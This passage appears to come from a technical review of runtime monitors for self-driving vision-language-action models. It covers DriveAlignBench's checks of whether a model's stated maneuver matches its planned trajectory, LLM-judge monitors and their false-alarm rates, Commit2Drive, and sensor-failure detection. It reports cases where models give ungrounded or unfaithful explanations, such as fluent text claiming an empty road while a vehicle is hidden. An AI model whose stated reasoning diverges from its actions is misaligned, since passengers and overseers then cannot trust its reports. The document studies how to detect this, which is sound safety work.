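Comparing a trajectory with its text helps only if the text describes something the car ought to do. If the text invents a vehicle and the car brakes for it, the two match and the monitor stays silent. Yu and colleagues therefore set a condition that a text *c* must meet, given the observations *o*, before anyone uses it as a standard:

*Reliable(c, o) = G(c, o) and S(m(c), o) and L(c, o)*

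*G* stands for grounding. A text that describes a vehicle ahead as "slower" fails it if the video doesn't clearly show the relative speed. *S* is the safety of the proposed maneuver, *m(c)*, which must not make a collision unavoidable, seriously endanger others, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law. *L* is logical coherence, which fails if, for example, a text proposes yielding to a merging vehicle by moving into that vehicle's lane.

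To build DriveAlignBench, the researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator AlpaSim, using 3D scenes reconstructed from real drives, and recorded 150 pairs of text and trajectory. They chose scenes to cover 40 categories of road, weather and traffic, then favored drives in which the model made kinds of decisions they had not yet collected. Two of the researchers labeled the texts by hand without looking at the trajectories, so that a sensible path could not make them lenient about a bad explanation.

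They rejected 50 of the 150 texts. Grounding failed in 43 of them, seven proposed an unsafe maneuver and six were incoherent, with six texts failing on two counts. Reliability varied widely with the maneuver:

| Decision in the text | Reliable texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
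| Change lanes | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yield | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The model described routine driving fairly well. It did worse when it had to infer which lane led where or whether a gap was large enough, and only 11 of the 25 texts that cited the planned route were reliable. A developer could avoid most of the bad texts by restricting the monitor to routine maneuvers, but then it wouldn't check lane changes and overtaking. The percentages come from a collection chosen for variety, so they don't show how often a car on an ordinary commute would produce a bad text.

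### Comparing words with a path

For the 100 pairs with reliable texts, the annotators then judged whether the trajectory matched the stated maneuver. They called a pair inconsistent if the trajectory contradicted the maneuver, left it out, or departed from it too far to count as that maneuver. For example, slowing down without stopping is inconsistent with a text that calls for a complete stop. The annotators found 26 of the 100 pairs inconsistent.

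That judgment is hard to automate because the text refers to lanes, gaps and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions and headings. Yu and colleagues built three monitors, each using richer information than the last.

The rule-based monitor converts the text and the trajectory into labels from one fixed list. It finds maneuvers in the text using a dictionary of 200 phrases, and it labels the trajectory by applying thresholds to speed, acceleration and curvature. The pair passes only if every maneuver in the text also appears in the trajectory, in the same order.

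The ego-frame monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model, which can handle wording that nobody listed. "Ego" means the car itself, and the ego frame describes movement relative to the car's starting position and heading. The judge receives the text and one point of the trajectory every 0.8 seconds, with the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration. It scores how well the text matches the trajectory, from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear consistency), and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

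The lane-aware monitor gives the same kind of judge additional evidence from a detailed map. Software lists the routes open to the car from its current position and selects the one with the smallest value of

*e₀² + e₁² + … + e₆₄²*

where each *e* is the sideways distance between a point on the trajectory and the center of the lane. The judge then receives these offsets and their changes over time, which show whether the car is holding its lane, nudging within it or leaving it.

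One recorded plan shows why the map matters. The text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The trajectory ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading, and the ego-frame monitor flagged it as inconsistent. But the lane itself bent to the right. The car began 0.96 meters right of the lane's center and finished 0.54 meters left of it, so it had moved

*0.96 + 0.54 = 1.50 meters to the left*

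within a lane that curved about 8 meters to the right. The lane-aware monitor correctly accepted the plan. Bends like this one may also have distorted the left-right comparison by Manalu and colleagues.

If a car drifts into an exit lane by mistake, the software would measure it against that lane as the best-fitting route, so the car might appear well centered. However, the judge also receives the route's heading change, which may reveal some of these errors.

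### Accuracy and speed

A useful monitor has to catch most inconsistent plans without raising too many false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of inconsistent plans that raise an alarm. The *F₁* score combines them and is high only when both are:

*F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The best monitor, which combined lane evidence with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 21 of the 26 inconsistent pairs and 4 of the 74 consistent ones. Its precision was 21 ÷ 25, or 0.84, its recall was 21 ÷ 26, or 0.81, and its *F₁* was 0.82. Yu and colleagues tested each judge-based monitor with four judges:

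| Monitor | Judge | Inconsistent pairs flagged (of 26) | Consistent pairs flagged (of 74) | *F₁* | Median time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Ego-frame | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 27.2 s |
| Ego-frame | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 2.91 s |
| Ego-frame | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | Not timed |
| Ego-frame | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.093 s |
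| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | Not timed |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.102 s |

For comparison, a device that raised an alarm on all 100 pairs would have an *F₁* of 0.41, slightly better than the rule-based monitor.

Lane evidence helped all four judges, mostly by reducing false alarms. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that ran on a single graphics processor, did better with lane evidence than the much more capable Opus 5.5 did without it. Across the judges, lane evidence corrected false alarms on 21 different pairs, and in 16 of these the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a meter. Some of the gain may have come from the instructions, because the researchers also adapted the scoring guide and worked examples to the new evidence.

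Several of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the nearly stationary car was still creeping at a few centimeters per second. It also flagged a text about keeping distance because the car sped up slightly, although the annotators considered the plan consistent and safe. The judge had no measurement of the gap to the vehicle ahead, so it had to infer from the car's own speed whether the car was keeping its distance.

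Speed is a harder problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes 3.75 seconds to reach a verdict with lane evidence. In that time, a car moving at 15 meters per second travels 56 meters, and more than half of the 6.4-second plan is over. Qwen3.5-4B takes about 30 seconds, so its verdict arrives long after the plan has ended. Most of this time goes into generating hidden reasoning before the answer. Yu and colleagues have no timing for the most accurate judge, Opus 5.5, because they used a batch service that doesn't report the time for each query.

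Jev 1.14 is faster because it generates no text and only returns a probability for each of the five scores. With lane evidence, it processed 9.8 plans a second, just short of the ten that the car produces, though one verdict in twenty took longer than 0.156 seconds. These times include the network connection to a remote server but not the time needed to prepare the lane evidence. Jev was the only judge that came close to keeping pace, but it was also the least precise, flagging 22 of the 74 consistent pairs. Checking every plan may be unnecessary because each one overlaps heavily with the next, but nobody has established how often the monitor would need to run.

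### Mismatches and danger

An inconsistent plan can still be safe, for example when a car announces a lane change but stays in its lane. The annotators therefore also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it. Among the 100 pairs with reliable texts, 7 of the 26 inconsistent trajectories (27 percent) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3 percent). If inconsistency were unrelated to danger, at least seven of the nine unsafe trajectories would be inconsistent in only about one in a thousand such samples. The link is therefore probably real, but the same people assigned both labels, and nine unsafe cases are too few to measure its strength.

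Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with two that ignore the text. SelfOracle, which they tested with two kinds of network, raises an alarm when camera images look unlike its training images. Time Headway raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. Because unsafe plans were scarce, they also searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 more unsafe trajectories with reliable texts.

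| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Extra unsafe plans flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, single-layer network | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational network | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Time Headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Rule-based | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Ego-frame, Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |

With a similar number of false alarms, the lane-aware monitor caught seven unsafe plans and the better version of SelfOracle caught three. This suggests the text can provide useful warnings, but it doesn't show that reading it beats the best alternatives. The researchers describe both comparison monitors as simple reference points, and AlpaSim doesn't provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that stronger monitors need. The advantage of lane evidence also disappeared in the extra scenes, where Opus 5.5 flagged seven plans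 with or without it.

A consistency monitor can't detect a dangerous plan that matches its text, as happened with two of the nine unsafe plans and five of the 15 extra ones. The researchers also excluded 50 pairs because their texts were unreliable. All 150 pairs included 17 unsafe trajectories, so eight were among the excluded 50. The monitor isn't designed to use the texts that came with those eight, and a moving car would have no annotator to set them aside.

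### Choosing when to raise an alarm

Developers can make a monitor stricter or more lenient by moving the score at which it raises an alarm. The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 behaved as follows on the 100 reliable pairs:

| Alarm at a score of | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 2 or lower | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 3 or lower | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 4 or lower | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The right setting depends on what an alarm triggers. Yu and colleagues suggest the strictest setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback maneuver, and the most lenient for a minor one, such as saving the plan for later review. At the strictest setting, though, the monitor misses almost three quarters of the inconsistent plans. The researchers measured these trade-offs on the same pairs they used to compare the monitors, so a developer would have to confirm any chosen threshold on new data.

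Another option is to wait for a second alarm. The car replans every tenth of a second, so a better plan may replace a bad plan before the car has carried out much of the bad plan. Yu and colleagues tested several waiting rules on 92 pairs with enough history, of which 25 were inconsistent. They used lane evidence, with Qwen3.5-4B as the judge.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | *F₁* |
|---|---|---|---|
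| Current plan flagged | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Two consecutive plans flagged | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Three consecutive plans flagged | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Two of the last three flagged | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Three of the last five flagged | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Converted into counts, the results show that the single-plan rule caught 22 inconsistent pairs and raised 16 false alarms. Requiring two consecutive flags reduced the false alarms to 2 but caught only 15 pairs. Requiring three caught only 11 and still raised 2 false alarms. The voting rules did worse than the single-plan rule on both measures, perhaps because they can raise an alarm over earlier plans that the car has already replaced.

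Waiting for the second flag adds a delay of only a tenth of a second if the judge can check plans as fast as the planner produces them. Qwen3.5-4B is too slow for that, so this experiment shows only how the rule would sort recorded plans. The rule still needs to be tested with a judge fast enough to use on the road.

### Why most alarms could still be false

Unsafe trajectories made up 9 percent of the reliable pairs in DriveAlignBench. On public roads they are presumably much rarer, which greatly reduces the chance that any given alarm is a real warning. If *p* is the share of plans that are unsafe, the best monitor's results (7 of 9 unsafe plans flagged and 18 of 91 safe ones) give

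*P(unsafe | alarm) = (7/9)p ÷ [(7/9)p + (18/91)(1 − p)]*

In the benchmark, where *p* is 0.09, this comes to 7 ÷ 25, or 28 percent. Suppose instead that 1 plan in 10,000 were unsafe. A car that makes ten plans a second produces a million in about 28 hours of driving, and 100 of these would be unsafe. The monitor would flag about 78 of the unsafe plans and 197,800 of the 999,900 safe ones. About 1 alarm in 2,500 would be real, and the monitor would raise about two alarms a second.

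Catching more of the unsafe plans would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught all 100, about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be real. Reducing false alarms would help far more. The monitor currently flags one in five safe plans, and it could flag no more than about 1 in 13,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

A better judge wouldn't solve the problem either. Of the 18 safe plans that the monitor flagged, 14 were inconsistent with their texts, but the mismatch was harmless. A perfect score means matching the labels of the human annotators, who marked 19 of the 91 safe plans as inconsistent, so even a perfect monitor would raise slightly more false safety alarms than the one with Opus 5.5. To be a practical emergency trigger, the monitor would have to distinguish dangerous mismatches from harmless ones, perhaps by checking whether the trajectory passes close to anyone.

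The calculation depends on several assumptions. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration; at 1 in 1,000, about 1 alarm in 250 would be real. The calculation also applies the benchmark's error rates to everyday driving. The researchers chose varied scenes for the benchmark, and long stretches of simple lane keeping would probably cause fewer false alarms. The calculation also assumes that every text is reliable, but only two thirds of the benchmark's texts were. Finally, it counts each plan as a separate event, although successive plans are so similar that alarms would come in bursts. Grouping each burst into one incident would reduce the number of alarms, but nobody has measured by how much.

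Waiting for two consecutive flags would help, but probably not enough. Suppose the rule cut the best monitor's false safety alarms by the same factor of eight as it cut Qwen3.5-4B's false alarms, and lost the same share of correct alarms. About 1 alarm in 470 would then be real. This estimate is optimistic, because harmless mismatches that last for several plans would still raise alarms.

These estimates come from one model in one simulator, and the labels are uncertain too. After a joint practice round, a second person independently labeled only ten pairs, agreeing with the first on reliability in nine and on consistency and safety in all ten. In the additional hazardous scenes, the annotators initially agreed on reliability in only 13 of 19 cases. Yu and colleagues ran every monitor on recorded plans and never let an alarm affect the driving, so they could not show whether acting on the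 alarms would make a car safer.

### Binding the planner to its decision

Developers can also try to prevent mismatches by training the planner to do what the text states. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a model that turns its decision into a commitment with two parts, a maneuver and a number. The maneuver is to stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate. The number is a stopping distance for a stop and a target speed for the other maneuvers, as in "slow down to 4 meters per second."

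Because the list is so short, a simple rule can determine which decision a trajectory carries out, without a language model or a map. The rule uses the vehicle's speed over the next three seconds. A final speed below 0.5 meters per second counts as a stop. Otherwise, a drop of more than 1 meter per second counts as slowing, a rise of more than 1 meter per second as accelerating, and anything else as keeping speed.

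The commitment passes through a Maneuver Bank, which stores a learned numerical code for each of the four decisions. The planner receives both this code and its own representation of the scene, so it could still learn to ignore the decision, as Alpamayo's action expert can. Training on ordinary recordings does little to prevent this, since each scene comes with only one decision and one trajectory.

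Zhang and colleagues address this by giving the same scene several correct answers. They recalculate the expert driver's path at other speeds to produce versions in which the vehicle stops, slows down and so on. Software removes versions in which the vehicle would hit another road user or break one of the software's traffic rules, such as by accelerating toward a red light. During training, the planner has to produce the version that matches the stated decision. The images are identical each time, so the planner has to use the decision to determine which version to produce.

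In *Commit2Drive*, the stated decision did not match the planned trajectory on 0.4 percent of recorded validation frames, compared with 66.4 percent for MindDrive, the model from which it was developed. When the models drove in the CARLA simulator, the mismatch rates were 1.8 percent for *Commit2Drive* and 83.5 percent for MindDrive, but the 1.8 percent figure comes from only ten routes. MindDrive is also a weak baseline on this measure, because the speed decisions in its training data matched what the expert driver did on only 40 percent of the labeled frames.

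*Commit2Drive* reports a stronger result from forcing a different decision into the model. The trajectory followed the new decision on at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive. Removing the recalculated trajectories raised disagreement from 2 to 25 percent, so they account for much of this improvement. By this measure, *Commit2Drive*'s speed decisions are far more faithful than the explanations in the earlier intervention tests, though the evidence covers only speed in simulated driving.

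On the validation frames where MindDrive's decision and trajectory disagreed, the decision was wrong in 71 percent of cases and the trajectory in 13 percent. A consistency alarm can therefore signal an error, but it does not identify which output is wrong. If other models behave similarly, a car that responded to the alarm by forcing its trajectory to match the text would often replace a good plan with a bad one.

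The model in *Commit2Drive* learns to make its plan agree with its stated decision, but nothing enforces that agreement on the road. The paper notes that its simple rule could detect any remaining violations during a drive, but doesn't use it that way. The model also replans continually, so the motion the car carried out differed from the stated decision on 52.4 percent of frames. A passenger who reads "slow down" may feel the car speed up a second later, even though the plan and the text matched when the message appeared.

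A commitment also covers only what the car will do. The reason behind it can still be false, and a planner trained to follow decisions will carry it out anyway. However, the design lets engineers insert decisions from conventional rules, such as stopping when a collision is close. This required no retraining, but the model's driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57.

Other teams have pursued the same goal in different ways. *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aligns a vision-language model's decisions with those of a separate driving model. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm generates several possible actions and selects the one whose predicted outcome matches its written plan.

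### Reasonableness monitors

The idea of checking a machine's explanations while it runs predates driving VLAs. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain what the neighboring parts are doing. If it cannot, the missing explanation is a warning that either a part or the communication between parts has failed.

Gilpin and Kagal (2019) tested a version of this monitor in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*. The software first breaks a description into an actor, an action and an object, then looks up related facts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It applies explicit rules, including some from the Massachusetts driving manual, and produces a judgment with a reason. For example, a camera system might report "a wall crossing the street" (Gilpin, 2019, *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*). The monitor would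 reject this report because its rule for movement requires the actor to be alive or pushed by something else. For a plan to drive on with someone in the way, the monitor's explanation was "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable."

The monitor correctly judged 82 of 100 scene descriptions and all 24 vehicle actions. Those 24 cases were every combination of four traffic-light states, three motions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so the perfect score shows only that the rules covered a very small set of situations. Gilpin and Kagal expected accuracy to fall with the more complex rules that a working vehicle would need, and Gilpin had not been able to test the system on a deployed machine with real data. In a survey, 100 people rated how convincing the monitor's explanations were, giving an average of 3.94 out of 5, but this is not evidence that the explanations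 were correct.

Such a monitor could reject some of the absurd or incoherent texts that *Drive the Thoughts* left to human annotators. It would do little about the most common failure in DriveAlignBench, which is a plausible but false claim. For example, "A woman crossing the street" sounds reasonable even when there is no woman.

To catch that kind of error, a monitor needs separate evidence about the scene. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) added a synthesizer, a component that compares the explanations from several monitored parts and resolves their conflicts. She demonstrated it on a simulation based on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Gilpin's *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* presents a version in which the camera system's labels were inconsistent, and its monitor recommended discounting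 them. The lidar monitor reported a large moving object to avoid, while the driving-tactics monitor reported no reason not to proceed. The synthesizer favored the lidar evidence and recommended veering and slowing down, because the car was traveling too fast to stop suddenly.

The synthesizer ranks passenger safety first, and none of its goals covers people outside the car. The pedestrian benefits only because, under the rules, a large moving object nearby counts as a threat to the passenger. The approach also requires at least one sensor to still have a usable view of the road.

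## Detecting when the vehicle cannot observe the road properly

There are four main kinds of observation failure, and a detector that catches one of them may miss the others completely.

| Observation failure | Example | Detector most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or misaligned sensor | A camera stops sending images, or a knock turns it by one degree | Self-test, or a cross-check for misalignment |
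| Blocked or blinded sensor | Mud, fog or low sun hides the road | Image-quality test, or a cross-check with a sensor that still works |
| Working sensor in an unfamiliar scene | Floodwater covers a road that the training images showed only dry | Reconstruction error or an out-of-distribution score |
| Confident misreading | Perception reads a 35 mph sign as 85 | Cross-check with independent evidence, such as a map |

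A confident misreading is usually the hardest failure to catch. When the black sticker altered the speed sign, the camera worked, the view was clear and the sign was a familiar kind of object, so tests for the other three failures could all have passed. Comparing the reading with a map that had the street's real speed limit would have revealed the error.

### Testing the sensors

A self-test checks whether a sensor is working as designed. For a camera, software counts the images that arrive, checks their time stamps, and reads the camera's temperature and voltage. If several images in a row fail to arrive, the software outputs a fault code for that camera.

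A misaligned camera still delivers sharp images on time, so it needs a different test. The software predicts where fixed features such as lane lines should appear in the image, then measures how far from there they actually appear. The threshold has to be tight, because a camera turned by one degree misplaces an object 50 meters away by

*50 × tan 1° = 0.87 meters*

or about a quarter of a lane.

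Self-tests don't detect problems outside the sensor, so a working camera facing a fog bank passes all of them. An image-quality test can measure contrast, count overexposed pixels, or look for a patch that never changes while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. Developers can also train a network on examples of fog and glare to output the probability that the view is degraded. The car raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a cutoff. Setting the cutoff too high lets the car drive into fog without an alarm, but lowering it causes more false alarms on ordinary gray days.

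A cross-check compares what different sensors report about the same object. The software first converts their measurements to a common time and position, then matches the objects that they probably share. For the distance to a vehicle ahead, it can calculate

*d = |x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)*

where *x₁* and *x₂* are the two measurements and *σ₁* and *σ₂* are their typical errors. Suppose the camera software places the vehicle at 40 meters, with a typical error of 3 meters, and lidar places it at 30 meters, with a typical error of 0.1 meters. Then *d* is about 3.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, a value above 3 occurs by chance only about three times in 1,000, so a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm here.

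The alarm shows that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong. A cross-check also misses conditions that degrade both sensors, such as smoke dense enough to block a camera and scatter a lidar's laser light. Radar works much better through smoke and fog but gives a coarser picture of the scene. A car with only cameras can compare one camera with another, which would reveal mud on a single lens but not fog around the whole car.

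### Testing for unfamiliar scenes

SelfOracle, one of the two monitors that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, detects unfamiliar images with an autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds an approximation of the image from that code. Because the code is too short to hold every detail, the network learns the patterns that its training images share. It should therefore rebuild a familiar street fairly well and an overturned truck badly. The reconstruction error is the average difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.

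Yu and colleagues trained their versions on 125,969 simulator images from 630 scenes, none of which appeared in the benchmark. They set *ε*, the parameter that determines the alarm threshold, to 0.05. In SelfOracle, *ε* is the share of normal images that a developer accepts as false alarms, so about 5 percent of normal images should exceed the threshold. At ten images a second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds, although the alarms would tend to come in bursts.

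An image's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. This probably contributed to SelfOracle's weak score on DriveAlignBench, where it caught at most three of nine unsafe plans. Reconstruction error can also miss conditions that a developer wants to detect, such as dense fog. Fog turns much of the image smooth gray, which an autoencoder may reconstruct easily even if its training images contained no fog.

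An out-of-distribution score looks for unfamiliar scenes in a different place, inside the driving network. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, that it uses for driving. During development, engineers record the features from many normal drives and calculate their average, *μ*, and a matrix, *Σ*, that describes how they vary together. One common score for a new image with features *f* is

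*D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)*

With a single feature, *D* would be the number of standard deviations between the new image and the average. Engineers might set the threshold so that 99 percent of images from other normal drives score below it. The method typically misses an unusual image when the network's features don't capture what is new about it. If the network never had to distinguish a deep flood from a wet road, the two may produce almost the same features and therefore almost the same score.

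Calibrated uncertainty uses the network's own confidence. A detector is calibrated if, among all the objects it reports with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent are really there. Engineers test this by sorting detections into groups with similar confidence and calculating

*ECE = Σ (nᵦ ÷ N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|*

where *ECE* is the expected calibration error, *nᵦ* is the number of detections in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose 600 detections have a confidence of 0.9 and 540 of them are correct, while 400 have a confidence of 0.8 and only 240 are correct. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.2, so the *ECE* is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. Engineers can then correct the confidence values and have the car raise an alarm when the corrected value falls below a chosen limit.

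The correction is valid only for conditions like those in the test. A detector calibrated on clear days may report 90 percent confidence in fog and be right only half the time. Some developers train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, but networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake with equal confidence.

### When damaged images change the explanation

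A VLA's text may change when its images get worse, which makes the text another possible warning sign. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested this with Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. They ran each scene once with clean images and once under each of eight kinds of damage, applied to all the cameras together. The damage included fog, with visibility of about 500 meters at its lightest and about 100 meters at its heaviest, and noise, with the lowest level resembling ordinary camera noise and the highest resembling images taken in very low light.

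They counted the text as changed if even one word differed. They also measured how far the trajectory moved from the one planned with clean images, and called the move large if it exceeded 5 meters. The last two columns show how well a changed text would have worked as an alarm for large moves.

| Damage | Increase in average error | Texts changed | Large moves | Large moves flagged | False alarms among other cases |
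|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Noise, level 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Too bright | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Noise, level 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Too dark | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Noise, level 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
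| Noise, level 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

Across all eight conditions, the average deviation was 21.8 meters when the text changed and 4.1 meters when it stayed the same, a ratio of 5.3. These distances are easy to misread. The formula squares the gap at each of the 64 points on the trajectory, adds the squares and takes the square root:

*deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)*

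If every point moved by the same distance, the deviation would be eight times that distance, because √64 = 8. A deviation of 21.8 meters would then mean about 2.7 meters per point, and 4.1 meters would mean about half a meter. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation above 5 meters as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. But if the gap grew steadily from zero, a 5-meter deviation would move the endpoint only about 1.1 meters. These conversions don't change the ratio of 5.3 between the 21.8-meter and 4.1-meter deviations.

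A large change in the planned trajectory is not necessarily an error either. With clean images, the planned trajectories were on average 2.00 meters from the recorded drive. Darkening the images moved more than half of them by more than the threshold but increased the average error by only 0.05 meters, so many of the new trajectories must have been about as close to the recorded drive as the old ones. The alarm detects that the plan has changed. The experiment does not show how often the new plan would have caused a crash.

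### Why the link does not show that the reasoning was to blame

The text and the trajectory depend on the same images, so fog can change each of them separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and call the link "correlational rather than causal." They also report a correlation of *r* = 0.99 across the eight kinds of damage, but this shows only that harsher damage disturbs both outputs more.

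The experiment may also have created part of this link. Alpamayo uses random numbers to choose its words and to create the noise from which its trajectory starts. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run so that the same input would give the same output. But if both steps draw on one sequence of random numbers, a longer text uses up more of it, and the trajectory starts from different noise. The trajectory would then change with the text even if the text's meaning had no effect on it. Running the clean images several times with different seeds would show how large this effect is, but *Lost in Fog* reports no such control.

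One of its results would fit this explanation. Under the heaviest noise, the deviation in cases with a changed text was about 23 meters, hardly more than the average of 21.8 meters across all conditions. The difference would probably be larger if the damage to the images caused most of the deviation.

An intervention like those of Manalu and colleagues could show whether the changed text caused the deviation. A tester would give the model foggy images but insert the text it had generated from the clean ones. If the text was the cause, the trajectory should return most of the way to its original path.

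Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran one experiment on the text, limiting the model to a single token so that it could not write an explanation. Its average error across all conditions was 2.33 meters, compared with 2.06 meters when it could write one, and the full text helped in every condition. This is evidence that generating text improves R1's driving, but not that the meaning of the text matters, because the extra tokens also give the model more computation. The researchers note that separating the two effects would require a control with meaningless filler of the same length.

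A car also cannot yet use a changed text as an alarm on the road, because in fog it has no clean image of the same moment to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing texts from consecutive moments, or training a small network to use the text alone to predict large deviations, but they tested neither. Each of their runs took 8 to 15 seconds, so a second run for comparison would also have been far too slow.

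Cleaning up the images did not solve the problem either. Six standard filters reduced the average deviation, about 22 meters, by 0.3 to 0.7 meters, and none of the reductions was statistically significant. Filtering reduced the deviation when it was very large but increased it by 7.9 meters when it was small. A car would therefore have to detect how badly its images were degraded before it could use a filter safely.

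### How fluent text hides a bad view

In one case from *Lost in Fog*, Alpamayo-R1 generated "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" from the clean images. With damaged images, it generated "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention," although the vehicle was still there. The second sentence gives no sign of a problem with the cameras, and someone who read only that sentence would assume the road was empty.

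The model produces such a sentence because it has to generate some text whatever the images contain. If noise hides the vehicle ahead, little trace of it remains in the tokens the language model receives. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the language model then falls back on wording common in its training. Phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" appeared with essentially the same confidence whether the images were clean or damaged. The model can therefore produce the same sentence when the road is empty and when noise hides a vehicle.

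The action expert uses the same tokens, so it may also plan as if the road were empty, and a consistency monitor would then find no mismatch to flag.

A stable explanation doesn't prove that the vehicle has a good view either. Under the heaviest noise, the explanation stayed exactly the same for more than a third of the large trajectory changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose training a model to express doubt when its images are poor. This might help, but the text would still depend on those images. An image-quality test or a lidar cross-check outside the VLA can provide evidence that isn't available from the model's text.

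### Glare and dust in Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of that software in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By the time it finished the preliminary stage in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions in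 Tesla's responses. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began work on an update the next day, in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may have been more crashes than NHTSA knows about, because Tesla's data and labeling were too limited to identify them consistently.

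NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026, opening document). In July it sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that amounts to a specification for testing a visibility detector. NHTSA asked for the detector's thresholds, correct and false alarms, and missed detections. It also asked how far the sensors can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare.

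Several questions are about how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. These delays add up. At 65 mph, a car travels about 29 meters every second, so a detector can correctly recognize poor visibility but do so too late to help the driver.

NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. In 2024, Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. It has also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's answers were due on August 12. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as under way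 after a crash in October.

### Smoke at a fire scene

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 105 vehicles in July 2026 because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall followed a June 20 incident in Las Vegas in which nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Smoke was obscuring an active fire scene that nobody had yet blocked off with cones. An empty Zoox vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it as it reversed, and emergency responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

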